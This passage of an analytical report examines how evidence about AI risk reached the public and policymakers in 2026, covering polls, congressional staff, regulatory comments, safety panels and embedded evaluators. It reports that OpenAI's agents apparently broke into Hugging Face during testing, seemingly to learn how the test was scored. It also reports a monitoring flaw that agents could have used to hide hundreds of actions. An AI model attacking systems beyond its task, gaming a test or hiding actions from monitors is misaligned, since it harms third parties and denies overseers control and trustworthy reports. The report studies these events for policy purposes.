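The first public report was also more credible than a developer's announcement because it came from Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Admitting that it had lost control of its agents was also against OpenAI's interest, although the admission showed customers how capable the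 agents were.

On 26 August, METR and another AI safety organization, Redwood Research, published their own reports. METR (August 2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. This made the incident evidence for a second claim, that AI may attack targets nobody chose for it, which the dispute in April had hardly addressed. AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack a network, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A person could have accepted everything Anthropic said about hacking ability and still expected AI to attack only the targets people chose.

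Officials' public positions changed little after the incident. Fortune reported on 18 August that Sacks was accusing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that President Trump still opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. Someone can accept that AI agents broke into a company and still think that licensing is a bad remedy, or that falling behind China is worse. The statements therefore show that the two men's policies stayed the same, but they do not show what either man believed about the risk.

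### Warnings and an example in focus groups

A small study compared the incident with warnings from company heads. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a *dial test*, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message. The firm tested a script about the dangers of AI on 28 and 29 July, then a revised script on 13 and 20 August.

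The first script cited warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer regarded future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

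This is weak evidence that examples persuade people better than warnings. The summary gives no group sizes or scores, and focus groups usually have only about ten people. The participants were members of the public, so their reactions may not show how experts or ministers would respond. Engagious was also apparently looking for arguments that would win support for safety rules, and it describes its result as a "compelling narrative" for those rules.

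The revised script also acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who already thought so. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had not been very convincing, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change might have made participants more receptive to the rest of the script. News coverage between the rounds might have had the same effect, even on people who didn't remember the incident.

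It is also unclear why the conservatives rejected the warnings. They may have distrusted the three men, or thought a catastrophe so unlikely that nobody's word would have persuaded them. The summary doesn't report what participants thought of the men or the risk beforehand. Participants also had to take the account of Hugging Face on trust, because they heard it from the same organizers. It may have persuaded them because it named a victim and described an event they could look up, which they couldn't do with a warning about the future.

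An experiment could settle some of this by randomly assigning people to scripts that differed only in that passage. If 40% of conservatives found the risk plausible after hearing the warnings and 55% did after hearing about Hugging Face, researchers would need about 170 conservatives for each script to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need the same number of liberals to learn whether the two groups reacted differently.

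In the first round, participants supported all six safety measures that Engagious proposed, such as government testing of AI and a way to switch it off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. They had other complaints about AI, including lost jobs and harm to children. Convincing people that a risk estimate is right may therefore do less to win their support for safety rules than campaigners assume.

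### Polls from March to November

National polls show little sign that the incident changed general opinion of AI. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question before and after the incident. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). In September, 53% did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the September poll had a margin of error of about three points, as the March poll did, a real change of up to four or five points could have gone undetected.

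In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Chance could produce a difference that small if the two polls were of similar size, and by August people could already have heard about Hugging Face. The September poll also came after a widely reported resignation by an Anthropic researcher and calls from AI companies for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed. The polls can't show which of these events affected opinion.

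The polls don't necessarily contradict the focus groups. Most of Engagious's participants learned about the incident from the script, and if most Americans hadn't heard of it either, it could hardly have changed their minds. Quinnipiac's question about daily life is also a poor measure of belief in hacking or catastrophe, because a person might conclude that AI agents could attack companies and still expect them to be useful at home. In the September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for comparison.

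Democrats and Republicans still differed on AI risk after the incident. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September YouGov poll, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the poll the Los Angeles Times reported in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that 53% of Republicans in another survey, by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so the gap need not mean that Republicans opposed safety rules.

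The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys in November. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited and 9% said the reverse. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so that finding doesn't depend on the wording. But comparing a poll from before July with a differently worded one from afterwards would show almost nothing about the incident's effect.

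Quinnipiac also found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those respondents may still have believed the warnings some of these leaders had given about dangerous AI, because the question didn't distinguish between trusting what the leaders say about the danger and trusting them to prevent it. One of the companies had just provided an example of the danger, and a person could reasonably conclude from the incident that Altman's warnings had been right and that his company couldn't control its own agents.

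## How lawmakers and regulators receive evidence on AI

Legislators and regulators may have to write rules that depend on a risk estimate, but most of them never see the original research. Staff, companies, campaign groups and, increasingly, AI models select and summarize it for them, so officials have to judge how far to trust both whoever made an estimate and whoever passed it on.

### What congressional staff use science for

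Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023), in *Science communication in Congress*, studied the staff who find and interpret scientific information for members of the US Congress. Between 2017 and 2019 they interviewed 16 staff in depth, then held structured interviews with 42 and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who were working in Congress on fellowships. For each major issue, they asked whether the office already had a position. *Strategic use* of science supports a position the office already holds, and *substantive use* helps it form a new one.

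*Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a Faunalytics summary for animal advocates, reports that congressional staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time. For fellows with scientific training, the figures were 68% and 18%, so the training apparently made little difference to how offices used science. Research in the 1980s found that congressional committees used science substantively about 17% of the time.

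An office that uses evidence strategically may have formed its position years earlier after careful study, but others can learn less from the evidence it presents. Suppose there are ten independent studies of whether a technology is dangerous, each with a 70% chance of being right. A study picked at random is 2.3 times as likely to find danger if the technology is dangerous as it is if the technology is safe. A staff member who searches all ten for one that finds danger will almost certainly succeed if the technology is dangerous, but will also succeed 97% of the time if it is safe. Success is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely if the danger is real, so a legislator who hears only about that study should hardly change their mind.

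The study predates the debate over AI, and its 73% figure probably doesn't apply to AI. The staff worked on energy, natural resources and science, which are among the most polarized subjects in Congress. Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* suggests that new issues leave more room for substantive use of evidence before the parties take sides. AI was still such an issue in some offices in 2026. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, told Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff came to him because their boss wanted "to do something on AI" and had given them no other direction.

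The difficulties of undecided offices are more likely to apply to AI. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94% of staff said they didn't have enough time when they were developing a position, compared with 67% when they were defending one. Staff developing a position also had more trouble accessing information and finding people to ask. An undecided office therefore depends heavily on whoever brings it usable evidence.

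Lawmakers often get their evidence on AI from companies. Transformer reports that company briefings make up for the lack of technical knowledge in Congress. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though not all of this concerned AI. Congress once had its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports between 1972 and its abolition in the 1990s. A board split equally between the two parties approved its studies, which gave both parties some reason to trust them. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office now does part of that work.

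Officials may also be more certain than the specialists they rely on. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey, run from April to July 2026, of current and former American officials and other experts, 70% of whom said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist, was surprised because she had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. The officials may have seen secret evidence, or they may all have heard the same briefings, in which case their agreement adds little to the evidence in those briefings.

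### Who cites research in public comments

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing a final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what evidence appeared in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that concerned AI and had led to a government response. After comments of under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary material were removed, 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments remained.

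An AI model extracted the citations, and the team checked its work against 101 comments they had coded by hand. They then used fixed rules, a second AI model and manual coding to sort the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. The second model was correct in 620 of the 623 classifications checked. The table shows how many sources each kind of commenter cited for every source a business cited in a comment of the same length.

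| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade associations did not differ significantly from businesses in how much research they cited. The figure of 5.6 for government bodies is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14.

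Some scholars fear *information capture*, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments alone. However, AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites. A link to something like Anthropic's technical post on Mythos Preview could be counted as a website rather than research, so the table may understate how much research businesses cite. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, which a count of citations in comments would miss.

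Commenters of every type often cited their own organization's work, and businesses did not do so reliably more than others. But 38 organizations, 5% of those examined, made 55% of the self-citations. A regulator who sees the same finding in several comments should therefore check whether those comments all rely on one source.

Tran and colleagues call civil society organizations *honest brokers*, people who widen the range of options, because these organizations cited a lot of evidence of every type. This doesn't follow, since a campaign group can cite many court cases, articles and official documents that all support a single policy. The team did not record which policy each comment favoured or how it used its sources. They also mention a study by Furnas and colleagues, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both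 political sides.

The citations also do not show what regulators believed. In a survey the team describes, 115 former environmental regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, and Love argues that they did so partly to defend their decisions in court.

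### Officials who consult AI

Some officials now get part of their evidence about AI from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a 2026 survey by the consultancy Penta Group in which 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The shares for experts and web searches were about the same. The figure for AI was 30% among Republicans and 23% among Democrats. The ten-point rise is too large to be luck if the earlier sample was about as large, but Axios doesn't explain how Penta recruited its respondents, and people who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

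Saying that an AI model "informs" policy could mean that it summarized an agency's report or that an official relied on it to form an opinion. In either case, an official who asks a chatbot about the dangers of AI is consulting a product made by a company that the resulting rules may affect. If the chatbot only repeats that company's announcements, its answers don't independently confirm them.

### The International AI Safety Report

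Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give countries a shared scientific account of AI risk. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel comments on drafts, but a separate team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the report and has full discretion over its content. AI companies and civil society groups also review drafts.

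This arrangement answers doubts about competence well, and it limits the influence of any one government or company. The contributors also disagree with one another. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the report, and Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser, think governments shouldn't base policy on the kind of forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute makes, yet the report used the institute's work.

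It is less clear how much of this disagreement reaches readers. In the full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the team considers reviewers' feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate", so the writers decide which objections to include. They do describe uncertainty, for example by calling a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. But a minister can't tell from this range how many experts expect each outcome.

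The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has more formal ways to record dissent. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they fail, they can set out alternative interpretations, express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and attach dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. Bommasani, who later helped write the 2026 AI report, regards that report as a summary of evidence and wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to develop a scientific consensus as well.

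Bengio's views may also make some readers doubt the report. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI. The evidence may have led him to that view, but a reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated has reason to discount the report's warnings and give more weight to any reassuring findings.

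### The case against a single panel

A single authoritative panel may hide how divided its members are. Suppose ten experts judge independently whether a risk is high, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If a minister learns only that a majority said "high", the likelihood ratio is about 18. If the minister learns the exact split, the ratio is about 160 for eight to two and 5.4 for six to four. A panel that publishes just its majority view makes a six-to-four split look like more than three times stronger evidence than it is. Real AI experts share much of their evidence, so these ratios would be lower in practice.

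Whoever appoints a panel can exclude dissenters before it meets, for example by choosing nuclear scientists only from certain employers. Bommasani warns that several bodies working in parallel could fragment a consensus. But appointing a second panel with different members is one of the few ways to find out whether the first panel's agreement depended on its membership.

A panel can also present value judgements as findings. The 2025 edition of the AI report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower focus avoids duplicating other work, but it is still a choice about which harms deserve attention. The 2026 edition also describes current methods of managing risk as improving but insufficient. Scientists can measure whether a safeguard works,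 but judging it insufficient also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

The United States declined to support the 2026 edition and opposed a separate United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has since released its *Preliminary Report*. Because the United States voted before the panel had published anything, it can't have been objecting to the findings, and better evidence alone is unlikely to change its position.

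### Government testing institutes

A testing institute can check a company's claim directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. The institute has no model to sell, which answers doubts about commercial interest. It also answers doubts about competence because, according to Transformer, the UK government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits to attract specialists.

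Doubts about the government's own interests remain. The UK's AI minister wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. His department also runs the institute, so the government is both promoting AI and testing it for danger, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors. Unlike the commission, which licensed reactors, the institute doesn't license AI models, so it has less power to act on what it finds.

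Institutes also depend on companies for access. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190*, an October 2026 issue of his newsletter, that the UK institute had regained access and that its American counterpart was moving to the White House. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so people who distrust him will have less reason to believe a reassuring test result from the American centre, and an alarming result would be more convincing than before.

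### Evaluators inside companies

Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because models can cause harm while a company is still using them internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But an incident at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents caused during testing, supports its argument.

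In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version that summer with METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms of the two arrangements.

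| | OpenAI's pilot, July to August | Anthropic and METR, from October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Two | Six |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments, with no company veto |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what it had removed | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that they are excessive |

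The OpenAI pilot found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. The published findings are credible because OpenAI had no commercial reason to want them known, but readers have much less basis for judging what the summary left out.

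Anthropic's terms do more to address doubts about its honesty, though the company still withholds customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of three levels, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, unlike METR.

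Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. His objection applies mainly when the evaluators find no problems. If they had time to review a random tenth of the company's records, and the records contained five separate serious problems, they would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence of safety, but the team's small size wouldn't make any problem it did find less real.

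On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, had set out its conditions before the agreement. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

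These arrangements do more to satisfy people who distrust AI companies than to satisfy those who think safety groups exaggerate. METR and Apollo exist to study AI risk, so a sceptic might expect them to find some. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose head had publicly played down Mythos Preview. Sceptics would find it harder to dismiss a warning from evaluators who expected to find nothing wrong, as the Lewis review gained credibility from including both defenders and critics of the Reactor Safety Study.

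### Laws that require outside audits

The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026 commits them to outside assessment, but it is voluntary, so a company can still end the assessments after an unwelcome finding. A law can prevent this by making them compulsory.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders check those disclosures. At the time, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would make developers publish safety plans and undergo annual third-party audits. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits.

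Compulsory audits address the concern that a company will submit to checks only when it expects to pass. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has an interest in keeping the work and may be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. An auditor can more easily establish whether a company ran the tests in its safety plan than whether those tests would have detected a dangerous model. A company could therefore pass an honest audit and still be unsafe. The California report also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, who may notice dangers that the plan didn't cover.

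The law was still changing in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft national framework of nearly 270 pages in June.
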